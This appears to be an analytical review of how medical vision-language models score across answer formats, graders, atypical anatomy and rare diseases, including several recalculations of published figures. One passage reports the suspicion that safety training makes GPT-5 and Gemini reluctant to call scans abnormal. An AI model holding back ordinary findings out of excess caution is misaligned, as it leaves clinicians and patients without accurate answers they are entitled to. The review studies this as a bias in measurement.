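*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) asks nine questions about each of 1,000 CT and MRI images. Four are about the body region, four are about the pathology (the specific disease or injury), and one asks whether anything is abnormal. Each set of four contains an open-ended question, a multiple-choice question, a yes/no question whose answer is "yes", and a yes/no question whose answer is "no". The wrong options for a pathology question come from the same body region, so recognising the region is not enough to answer it.

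The table gives pathology scores for six of the 12 models. Without the images, the models' multiple-choice scores fall to about 25%, so the questions evidently have four options. The "corrected" column therefore uses k = 4.

| | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" | Balanced accuracy | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 85.9% | 27.8% | 56.9% | 41.8% | 22.4% | 9.9% |
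| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.7% | 33.7% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 68.3% | 61.6% | 41.2% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 65.5% | 69.2% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 46.4% | 88.8% | 67.6% | 31.7% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.2% | 77.4% | 65.8% | 36.8% | 15.7% | 30.6% |

InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy depends heavily on whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". It answers "yes" for 86% of the pathologies that are present, but also for about 72% of those that are absent. Lingshu-32B tends to answer "no". It scores almost 40 points lower than InternVL3.5-8B when the correct answer is "yes" but 61 points higher when it is "no", which gives it a much higher balanced accuracy.

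The tendency to favor "yes" or "no" depends on the questions as well as the model. On Kale and Bajwa's chest X-rays, HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" to nearly everything except infiltration and, less often, cardiomegaly, but on this benchmark it barely favors either answer. Training can also reverse the tendency. After fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set, Lingshu-7B's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 84.3% on the "yes" items and fell from 78.8% to 65.3% on the "no" items. Its balanced accuracy rose from 67.9% to 74.8%, so training helped overall despite the drop on the "no" items.

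Wording matters as well. InternVL3.5-14B was right on 48.4% of the "no" items that asked "Are there signs of" a disease, and on 18.5% of those that asked whether a body part was "affected by" it. The two wordings went with different images, but that alone is unlikely to produce a 30-point gap. (Butsanets and colleagues report even lower figures for another wording: 7.71% for InternVL and 8.44% for GPT-5. Both look like misprints. That wording had 218 items, and no whole number of correct answers out of 218 gives either percentage. Restoring a lost first digit, to 47.71% and 78.44%, gives whole numbers and also reproduces each model's score over all 1,000 "no" items.)

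The results have a single score column for whether a scan is abnormal. Since 71.9% of the scans are, a model that always said "yes" would score 71.9%. The best of the 12 models, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 74.4%, while GPT-5 scored 27.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.8%. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes these two reluctant to call anything abnormal. That would fit GPT-5's score, since always answering "no" would score 28.1%, but it can't fully explain Gemini's, which is about ten points lower. Gemini may often have replied with neither word, which counts as wrong because the scorer checks for the expected word. Its scores on pathology items where the answer is "yes" and those where it is "no" add up to only 80.3%, whereas a model that ignored the images but always gave one of the two answers would total about 100%.

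Guessing accounts for much of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores. Correcting for it reduces InternVL3.5-8B's gap from 32 points to about 12. For MedGemma the correction goes too far, lowering the multiple-choice score to 15.7%, about half the open-ended score of 30.6%. A model can hardly be better at naming a disease unaided than at picking it from a list of four, so either the correction must be wrong to assume that MedGemma guesses at random, or the two scores measure somewhat different things.

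The 281 normal scans may be part of the reason. Every multiple-choice pathology question includes the option "no pathology seen", so a model that always chose it would score 28.1%. When Butsanets and colleagues withheld the images, MedGemma chose it almost every time. If the open-ended items accept "nothing abnormal" for the same scans, a model that always gave that answer would also score 28.1% on them, close to MedGemma's 30.6%. Reporting normal and abnormal scans separately would show how much of MedGemma's score comes from naming diseases.

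That option affects some models far more than others. Butsanets and colleagues varied how often the list contained it, from never to always. MedGemma's score fell from 60.9% to 50.2% and Lingshu-7B's from 59.2% to 49.1%, while two general-purpose models gained about two points each. Butsanets and colleagues conclude that medical models tend to answer as if disease is present. The yes/no results suggest the opposite, since both medical models are more accurate when the answer is "no". The scores in this experiment also differ from the main results, where MedGemma scores 36.8% with the option always present, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

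### An error in the averages

Butsanets and colleagues also average each model's nine scores to compare general-purpose models with medical ones. All nine groups are the same size, so each average should be the plain mean of the nine scores. It is for most models, but the published average for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B is 48.9% when its scores average 62.1%, and the one for MedGemma-4B is 51.5% when its scores average 62.3%. The published average for LLaVA-Med, an early medical model, is too high (48.2% instead of 46.1%).

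For MedGemma, the mistake is clearly in the average. The paper also breaks down MedGemma's results by question wording, and adding up that breakdown reproduces all five of the model's scores on pathology and abnormality, as well as its open-ended and multiple-choice scores on body region. The paper gives no such breakdown for HuatuoGPT-Vision, so that model's individual scores could conceivably be wrong.

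The corrections change the comparison a good deal:

| | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 7 general-purpose models | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Mean of the 5 medical models | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.6% (1st) | 63.6% (1st) |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.5% (10th) | 62.3% (2nd) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 48.9% (11th) | 62.1% (3rd) |

A general-purpose model still has the highest average, as Butsanets and colleagues found. But most of the support is gone for their broader suggestion that scale and general training give a stronger foundation than medical specialisation. The medical models as a group go from three points behind to one point ahead, and MedGemma comes within 1.3 points of a model more than three times its size.

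Even InternVL3.5-14B's remaining lead depends on format. Five of the nine groups are yes/no questions. Apart from the "yes" items in pathology and region, InternVL3.5-14B's largest advantage over MedGemma is on abnormality, where always answering "yes" would have done nearly as well. Without the abnormality group, MedGemma leads 63.2% to 62.3%.

### Changing the format and nothing else

RadImageNet-VQA uses the same images in every format, but its "no" items are about diseases that are absent, so the questions differ between formats. Several other studies keep the questions the same and change only the form of the answer.

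In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), a team at the data-curation company DatologyAI removed the answer options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and had a language model grade the free-text answers. The average accuracy of 27 small models (roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters) fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. If every question has four options, correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing lowers it to 70.1%, so guessing explains about 7 of the 37 points.

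Some of the remaining 30 may come from questions that need their options. One AI2D question asks which species in a food web would be directly affected if all the rabbits died, and the reference answer is "lions". Several species in a food web may be linked to rabbits, so without the options a sensible reader could name a different one. The DatologyAI team kept the options on questions that plainly depend on them, such as those that begin "Which of the following", and used circular evaluation there. The team presents the exercise as a data-curation problem. Data curation is DatologyAI's business, and the team released the resulting benchmark, DatBench, so it has an interest in finding existing benchmarks faulty, though the drop itself is easy to check.

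The DatologyAI team also report that strong models lose less than weak ones when the answer options are removed, but the model with the highest multiple-choice score lost nearly 35 points, only slightly less than the average. *From Small to Large* (2026), which tested 12 language models on medical questions without images, supports the claim better. Without the options, MedGemma-4B's score fell by 40.0 points and that of its 27-billion-parameter version by 37.6, the two largest drops. The gap between small and large models was also smaller in multiple choice than in free text.

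Elsewhere, correcting for guessing removes most of the average gap between formats. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 11 leading language models averaged 66% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, and 51% without the options. Correcting for guessing lowers the 66% to about 55%. The top score fell from 91% to 77%, and most of that drop remains after the correction, which lowers the 91% only to 88%.

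In *MMBU*, D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on biomedical images with 21 models, including Anthropic's Opus 5. On three kinds of classification, F1 scores averaged 0.187 higher with answer options than without, on a scale from 0 to 1. (F1 equals accuracy if each question has one answer and the model always gives one.) But choosing at random scores between 0.162 and 0.199 on these tasks. When the random-choice score replaces 1/k in the formula, the average score is about 0.11 with options, compared with 0.09 without them. A random guesser would therefore have gained most of the apparent benefit of seeing the options.

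Every conversion so far has made answer options look helpful. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restricting the answer format can also hurt. It took questions that a model had answered correctly in free text, including questions about everyday scenes from the GQA dataset, and used GPT-5.1 to turn each into a yes/no version and a multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma3 and GLM4.1V then got at least one of the two new versions wrong for more than 15% of the GQA questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions about counting and spatial relations were affected most.

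This design can only find losses because it leaves out questions that a model got wrong in free text and right with options, so it doesn't show which format gives higher accuracy overall. Each question also has two chances to fail, and some failures may come from the rewriting. Human checkers found 96.5% of the yes/no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice versions correct. If those errors are independent, about 8.5% of the questions have at least one faulty version, which could account for a fair part of a 15% loss.

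Fan and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 19% of its attention on the relevant part of the image when answering in free text, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. When they moved attention back to that region, accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA and by 2 to 3 points on V\*Bench, a set of some 300 questions about small details in large images. These gains are evidence that misplaced attention has an effect, but they are too small to support the claim that it is the main cause of the lost answers.

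### Do the rankings survive?

If changing the answer format lowered every model's score but kept the models in the same order, it would matter little to someone choosing between them. *Kendall's tau* is one measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

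*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven models with and without answer options. Tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree, was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on another set of high-resolution images, and 0.09 on A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 means that about 16 pairs kept their order and 5 did not. A language model from the same family as some of the tested models graded the free-text answers, and Rosenthal and colleagues did not systematically check its grading.

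RadImageNet-VQA shows a similar pattern for pathology. Calculated from the published scores of all 12 models, tau between the multiple-choice and open-ended rankings is 0.09. InternVL3.5-14B ranks first on multiple-choice questions but eighth on open-ended ones, while MedGemma ranks first on open-ended questions and sixth on multiple choice. Many of the open-ended scores are within a few points of one another, so the order is partly due to chance, but MedGemma leads the next model by 9.5 points.

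Model rankings can also change with how multiple-choice options are formatted. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote the same options in 48 ways, varying the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after them and the separator between options. They used circular evaluation, so the order of the options could not explain the differences. On A-OKVQA, one such switch moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last to first and shifted its accuracy by nearly 50 points. The researchers traced many of the large drops in accuracy to the tokenizer, which splits text into units before a model processes it. Some models' tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the answer letter never appears as a separate unit.

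That failure seems to be milder in newer models. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on V\*Bench across the 48 versions, a spread of about four points. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (November 2026), which studied questions about videos, found that shuffling or numbering the options had little effect. A four-point spread could still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

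Some evidence suggests, however, that carefully made options leave rankings mostly intact. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combined the options of several questions into one shared list, which makes it much harder to guess correctly. Five models lost between 4 and 14 points on three image and video benchmarks, but the only change in their rankings was that Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell behind Qwen3.5-4B on two of the three.

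Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for multiple choice in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*. They had several copies of GPT-4o propose wrong options based on typical mistakes, such as misreading the image or making a calculation error, then criticise and refine them. On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, four models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written options, 46.0% with options from a one-line prompt, and 40.7% with the refined ones. The questions, images and right answers stayed the same, so changing the wrong options alone moved the average by about five points. The four models ranked in the same order with all three sets of options.

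With this method Zhang and colleagues turned 20 datasets into VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of 9,018 questions. GPT-4o rated the new questions for correctness, and human checkers judged 95% of those with the top rating valid, compared with about half of those with the lowest. GPT-4o also wrote the wrong options and was one of the 33 models tested, which could have biased its score, though Qwen2-VL-72B beat it by 85.0% to 80.3%.

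These last two studies compare one kind of multiple choice with another. They show that model rankings can stay the same when the options get harder, so guessing is less likely to explain them. The studies are weaker evidence about free-text answers. Direct comparisons between multiple choice and free text range from fair agreement on V\*Bench to almost none on A-OKVQA and RadImageNet-VQA's pathology questions.

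### How much of a gap comes from the grader?

Zhang and colleagues prefer multiple choice mainly because free text is hard to score. They ran 12 models on VQAv2, a later version of the dataset behind the yes/no, number and "other" split, and scored the answers with its official word-matching rules. GPT-4o scored 32% under these rules and 88% after people corrected the cases where a right answer had been marked wrong. The rule-based ranking of the 12 models also barely correlated with a ranking based on meaning (rank correlation 0.09).

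Most studies now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. This works far better than matching words but adds its own errors. Zhang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o to grade the same answers on MM-Vet, a benchmark with long answers. Both versions ranked the 12 models identically, but the newer one's scores were consistently 6% higher because it tended to give full marks to nearly correct answers. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* found that changing the judge moved scores for identical answers by up to 14.7 points on its rating scale, and by up to 11.9 when ratings were reduced to right or wrong.

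Butsanets and colleagues had two people check 380 of their judge's decisions. The judge's decisions matched theirs 90.6% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts agreement for what chance would produce, was 0.72. Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, the same form as the correction for guessing.

The 90.6% is an average, and agreement was lower on pathology, where the format gap matters most. It was 81% with one reviewer and 77% with the other, compared with about 94% on body regions. For the total to reach 90.6%, about three-quarters of the checked answers must have concerned body regions.

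A judge's error rate of around 20% can matter a great deal when scores are low. Suppose a judge marks 9.9% of a model's answers right. If one in ten of the rejected answers was acceptable, the true score is about 19%, whereas if one in ten of the accepted answers was wrong, it is about 9%. A judge that is too strict can therefore distort low open-ended scores much more than one that is too lenient, and a single agreement figure combines the two kinds of error.

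In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, gave the same verdict on 96.6% of free-text answers. They could still be wrong where they agree, because both are OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes.

Even a perfect judge can mark a reasonable answer wrong if the reference answer doesn't fit the question. RadImageNet-VQA's references for body regions are broad terms such as "abdomen" or "knee". GPT-5 scored 70.7% when the open-ended question was "Which part of the body does this image belong to?" but 8.1% when it was "What specific anatomical structure is highlighted?" A model that answers the second question with a particular organ has followed the instruction but doesn't match the reference.

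The fine-tuning results suggest that much of the gap between formats arose because the models hadn't learned which terms the benchmark expected. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-OneVision identified the body region in 88.7% of multiple-choice questions and 48.4% of open-ended ones. Afterwards it scored 99.4% on both. On pathology, the three fine-tuned models showed no consistent gap, scoring 47%, 33% and 38% on multiple choice after correction for guessing, and 43%, 41% and 39% in free text.

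### What can one conclude from a format gap?

If a model scores higher with answer options than in free text on the same questions, it can pick out answers that it doesn't produce unaided, provided that the score with options is well above what guessing and elimination would give and people have confirmed the free-text grading. The gap doesn't show that the multiple-choice score was luck, or that the model failed to see the finding, since it may have described it in other words or at another level of detail.

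Some conversions change the task so much that even this conclusion doesn't follow. On MMBU's object-detection questions, the multiple-choice version asks a model to choose the right box from several, while the open version asks for a box's coordinates. A low score on the open version may reflect trouble with writing coordinates. Hiding the options can also leave the task unchanged. *From Small to Large* left out a set of questions whose answers were always "yes", "no" or "maybe", because a model would still face the same three-way choice without seeing the options.

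InternVL3.5-8B's pathology scores show how it performs in each answer format, not its "real" accuracy at recognising disease. Given four options, it picks the right one for 42% of the scans, compared with 25% for random guessing. Asked to name the problem, it gives an answer that the judge accepts for 10%, but the judge is wrong often enough on such questions for the true figure to be noticeably higher. Asked whether a particular disease is present, it usually answers "yes".

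The most relevant score for a user is the one whose format matches the job. Sorting scans into a fixed list of categories resembles multiple choice, provided the test uses the same list, including "no pathology seen" if most patients are healthy. Software that drafts reports has no list to choose from, so its buyers need the open-ended score, with radiologists checking a sample of the grading. Buyers of a tool that flags one disease need the yes/no results for both scans with the disease and scans without it.

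## Do models fail on rare cases that the average barely counts?

Many models do, and some of the clearest evidence comes from images of unusual anatomy. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 VLMs simple questions about medical images, such as how many kidneys a scan shows. The models averaged 71% on images of typical anatomy and 28% on atypical ones. Each variant is uncommon, so on a random sample of patients, a model would score nearly the same whether it got all the atypical cases right or none of them.

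### What "rare" can mean

Mayer and colleagues cite estimates of *prevalence*, how often a case occurs in the world: 1 in 800 to 2,700 births for extra fingers or toes, about 1 in 500 people for a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys fused at their lower ends), and about 1 in 10,000 for organs in mirror-image positions. Hospital records are a less reliable source for these estimates than they may appear. Eiz AlDin and Wu (2026) point out in *MIMIC-RD* that ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes, undercount rare diseases because many of these diseases have no code that maps directly to Orphanet, a rare-disease database.

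Researchers usually estimate *exposure*, how often something appeared in a model's training data, by counting words. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), for example, counts how often each of 1,000 kinds of object appears in the captions of LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Captions can leave out things in the picture, so these counts only approximate exposure. When developers keep a model's training data secret, outsiders have to count words in another collection and hope that it is similar.

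A case can also be rare in the benchmark, which anyone can check by counting items. This kind of rarity reflects the benchmark's design. For example, TDIUC has few questions about what objects are used for, even though objects with uses are common.

Finally, a case can be *atypical*, meaning that it departs from the usual form of a familiar thing. A case counts as atypical if its right answer differs from the one the usual form would give. A photograph of a hand with six fingers is atypical even if the benchmark contains hundreds of such photographs.

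Doctors tend to write up cases because they are unusual, so a disease that few hospitals see may still be well represented in the medical literature that models learn from. For example, *MMRareBench* (2026) has 1,756 questions and 7,958 images on rare diseases, all drawn from published case reports.

### A hundred unusual bodies

Mayer and colleagues' benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, contains 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, drawn from seven kinds of imaging, including X-ray, CT, ultrasound and ordinary photography. Each of the 34 questions applies to both typical and atypical images. One asks which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on. The right answer for an atypical image always differs from the answer for typical anatomy, so a program that ignored the images and answered from textbook anatomy would score 100% on the typical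 half and 0% on the atypical half.

Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions. Their average and the results of eight of the models were:

| | Typical | Atypical | Gap (points) | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 26.3 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 50.0% |
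| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 | 41.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 64.9 | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 69.0 | 76.0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 31.8 | 36.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives drops of "39–51%" for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Those are relative to each model's typical score. In percentage points the gaps are 26 to 41.)

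High scores on typical anatomy did not predict high scores on atypical anatomy. The four models with the highest typical scores (Gemini 2.5 Flash, its Lite version, GLM 4.5V and Qwen3-VL 8B) all scored below the 25-model average on atypical images. A small gap between the two scores can mean that both are low. Gemma 3 4B has the smallest gap because it gets most of the typical images wrong too.

The *bias rate* is the share of atypical images on which a model gives the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. It counts an answer of "two" for a single fused kidney, but not an answer of "four". The models answered "five" for 74% of the hands and feet with extra digits, and "two" for 96% of the fused kidneys. For GPT-5, correct answers and typical-anatomy answers together cover 93% of the atypical images, so it rarely made any other kind of error. More than half of Lingshu-7B's answers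 on atypical images were neither correct nor typical, so bias towards typical anatomy explains less than half of its failures.

Mayer and colleagues report that 41% to 95% of a model's errors, depending on the model, match typical anatomy. Students made the same kind of error, but far less often than the models. They were wrong on 17.0% of the atypical images and gave the typical answer on 11.7%, so about 69% of their errors match typical anatomy, which is within the models' range. Some questions also allow almost no other error. If the heart's tip is on the right, for example, the only wrong side is the left, which is the typical one.

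The gap also depends on how the scores are averaged. Weighting each of the 34 questions equally, rather than each image, widens GPT-5's gap from 36.0 to 46.3 points. But 15 of the questions have only one atypical image, so those 15 images get 44% of the weight. GPT-5's score of zero on 16 of the 34 variants is therefore weaker evidence about any one of them than it seems.

### Size, prompts and longer reasoning

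None of the usual remedies helped much, including larger models. The largest Qwen3-VL model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. It scored 78.0% on typical images, compared with 71.0% for the smallest, but on atypical images the scores were 25.9% and 25.0%. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised the typical score by 24 points and lowered the atypical score by 13, while the bias rate rose from 41% to 65%. The larger model was apparently more likely to give the textbook answer.

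A warning that the image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy" raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 in the eighth. Letting the models answer "Unsure" changed little, since they did so for only 2.5% of atypical images on average. More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5 scored about 43% or 44% on atypical images at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

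Mayer and colleagues then told the models that an image was probably atypical, and what the atypical answer would be. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images and fell from 80% to 42% on typical ones. The rise means little, because the prompt contained the right answer. The fall is more informative, because GPT-5 gave up many correct answers for a wrong one that the prompt suggested, which shows how easily a hint can outweigh the image. This experiment can't show whether expectations learned in training work the same way.

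It is also unclear where the failure arises. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to draw a box around every kidney, finger or other item in the counting questions, it drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of atypical ones. So the failure extends beyond the wording of the final answer. But drawing boxes is a separate skill, and Mayer and colleagues say their experiments do not pinpoint the source of the failure.

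One follow-up test reversed the gap. For 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues replaced the anatomical question with a choice between two clinical decisions, such as whether one resuscitation team is enough for a delivery when the ultrasound shows either one fetus or several. GPT-5 answered 88.6% of the atypical cases correctly and 22.9% of the typical ones. The models tended to pick the more cautious option, which was correct for the atypical cases, so the reversal did not come from better recognition of anatomy. The mean of GPT-5's two scores is 55.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Like answering "yes" to every question, this bias can produce a high score on one kind of case, here the rare one.

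### Newer models and five-legged animals

Most of the 25 models date from 2025. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a similar way on everyday subjects. It uses 554 pairs of pictures made with an image generator. One picture in each pair shows a familiar thing, and the other shows the same thing with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models answer multiple-choice questions about the number of parts.

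Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these figures come from a majority vote among 25 annotators per image, which hides individual mistakes. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual count. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

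On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if larger counts are harder. Accuracy showed no such decline on ordinary pictures, which suggests that the models often recall familiar numbers, such as how many legs a spider has, without counting. Models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

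Model size helped more here than in the anatomy test. Accuracy on altered images rose with size in every open family except Gemma 3, whose larger version also did worse on atypical anatomy. Warning the models about altered images raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main test, and turning it on for four models raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

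Scores for still newer models come from an older benchmark of the same kind, *VLMs Are Biased*. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 of the benchmark's questions in November 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, GPT-6 Luna 50.8% and Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. None of these is its developer's strongest model. The same paper raised Qwen3.8-27B's score to 91.1% by building two of the model's own improvements into its weights, a finer view of the image and a procedure for counting. Other questions from the benchmark helped shape those changes, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar material, but it shows that the failure is not a fixed property of VLMs.

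### Which mix should a user care about?

AdversarialAnatomyBench gives typical and atypical images equal weight, which no hospital's patients would do. Suppose that 1 case in 500 is atypical, the prevalence of a horseshoe kidney, and that the benchmark's average accuracies hold for these cases:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on typical images | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy on atypical images | 25.0% | 43.9% |
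| Total if half the cases are atypical | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Total if 1 in 500 is atypical | 89.8% | 79.8% |

At a realistic prevalence, where 0.2% of cases are atypical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's total score is 0.998 × 89.9 + 0.002 × 25.0, or about 89.8%. GPT-5 leads it by more than four points on the benchmark's own mix of cases but trails it by ten on the realistic mix. The two tie when about 35% of cases are atypical. The medical students would score 91.2% on the realistic mix, only 1.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the average hides the model's failure on three-quarters of the atypical cases.

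Errors are seldom equally serious. If they were, the realistic mix would be the right one and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be the better choice. Mayer and colleagues warn that overlooking a variant can lead to unsuitable treatment or a late diagnosis of related conditions. A surgeon who expects two separate kidneys and finds one fused organ has a serious problem, whereas a false report of a fused kidney may only mean that someone has to check the scan again.

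Errors that do more harm can be given more weight. In 10,000 cases, 20 of them atypical, GPT-5 would make about 998 more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the typical cases and about 4 fewer on the atypical ones. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice only if an error on an atypical case does more than about 264 times as much harm as an error on a typical one. At a clinic for congenital conditions where 1 case in 10 is atypical, the threshold drops to about 5 times.

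The appropriate mix therefore depends on the job, and 1 in 500 is only an example. A patient can be atypical in many ways, so the share of patients with *some* unusual anatomy is higher than the prevalence of any one variant. A tool that answers a single question about every patient will still meet mostly typical cases. The benchmark's even split is still useful, because it measures both accuracies with similar precision. (With 100 images on each side, the accuracies themselves are uncertain by several points.)

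### Very rare diseases in patient records

The most detailed breakdown by disease prevalence comes from a text-only study by Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026). *One Score, Two Decisions* gave language models a list of a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and asked for five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two of the small models were VLMs, but they too received only text. The main measure is *top-1 recall*, the share of patients whose confirmed disease the model lists first.

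The strata follow Orphanet's prevalence classes. Jiang and colleagues call a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and less rare if it affects at least that many. Only 372 of the 780 diseases in their collection have a documented class. They kept the rest separate, because if they had counted them as less rare, diseases of unknown prevalence would have made up 57% of that stratum and the models' scores on it would have roughly halved.

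Eight small open models each ranked the correct diagnosis first for at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare diseases, while seven of the eight scored between 33% and 41% on the less rare ones. Three larger configurations of DeepSeek-V4 scored 15.8%, 18.6% and 22.4% on ultra-rare diseases, compared with 40.5% to 49.5% on the less rare ones. The 22.4% is for the largest model with reasoning on, and it excludes 90 of 939 cases, mostly harder ones, for which the model gave no usable answer. On the cases this model completed both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points.

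Even the average for ultra-rare diseases combines very different results. Qwen2.5-VL-32B identified 18.2% of the diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in a million, but 0.4% of those that affect fewer than 1 in a million.

Jiang and colleagues show that letting a model answer only when it is confident can still leave many of its answers wrong. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed p/c, even if it picks out its correct answers perfectly. With p at 4.6% and c at 10%, the ceiling is 46%. This limit does not constrain the larger DeepSeek configurations, which answer at least 10% of all cases correctly.

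Very rare diseases might be harder to diagnose from a list of findings. But Jiang and colleagues report that a program that compares the findings with stored disease profiles got 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases right and 31.4% of the less rare ones, a much smaller decline. The program has an advantage, however, because many profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. The 25.6% is already corrected for some of this overlap, and a stricter correction lowers it to 5.2%, so it remains uncertain how much usable evidence the findings contain.

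### Counting patients or counting diseases

The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the average gives equal weight to each patient's case (a micro average) or to each disease (a macro average).

| Top-1 recall | Less rare, per case | Less rare, per disease | Ultra-rare, per case | Ultra-rare, per disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small models | 7–41% | about 10% | 0.7–4.6% | 1.3–4.9% |
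| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 12.7% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

When each case counts equally, the small models do about 9 to 25 times better on less rare diseases than on ultra-rare ones. When each disease counts equally, they do only about 2 to 6 times better, and the profile-matching program does better on the ultra-rare diseases. Most of the change comes from the less rare group, which has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of those patients, and five diseases account for nearly 60%. The models do well on these well-known diseases, which raises the per-case score.

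The 405 cases were published, not randomly sampled from a clinic's patients, so they reflect what researchers collected and wrote up. Per-disease averaging avoids that problem, but it counts a disease with one patient as much as one with hundreds. The finding that holds under both methods is that the small models identify fewer than 5% of ultra-rare cases.

### Is it prevalence or exposure?

A model learns about diseases only from its data, so low prevalence can hurt accuracy only because the model sees less training data about rare diseases, or because those diseases tend to share some other property, such as less distinctive findings. If limited data is the only cause, a rare disease that many papers describe should cause no special trouble.

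Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two. They could not see the models' training data, so they used a stand-in: the number of patients with each disease in their own collection, which partly reflects how much has been published about it. The per-disease gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases was 0.159, or 15.9 percentage points. When they compared only diseases with the same number of patients, the gap was 0.151, about 95% as large. They also paired each less rare disease with an ultra-rare one of similar frequency, and found a gap of 0.169. (These gaps exceed what the small models' per-disease averages allow, so the seven models or the diseases in this comparison must differ from those in the table.)

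Jiang and colleagues do not conclude that exposure explains almost none of the gap, though their result implies this if taken at face value. The number of patients in a collection is a crude proxy for what a model read in training, and if the proxy is poor, controlling for it removes little of exposure's real effect. Their matching also yielded only 13 pairs, too few to detect a difference below about 0.118. They say the analysis limits how much exposure could explain but does not isolate an effect of prevalence. They also cite a contrary result from the rare-disease benchmark RareArena, where accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer but did vary with how often the medical literature mentioned them. RareArena takes its cases from published reports, which weakens the usual link between how rare a disease is and how much is written about it.

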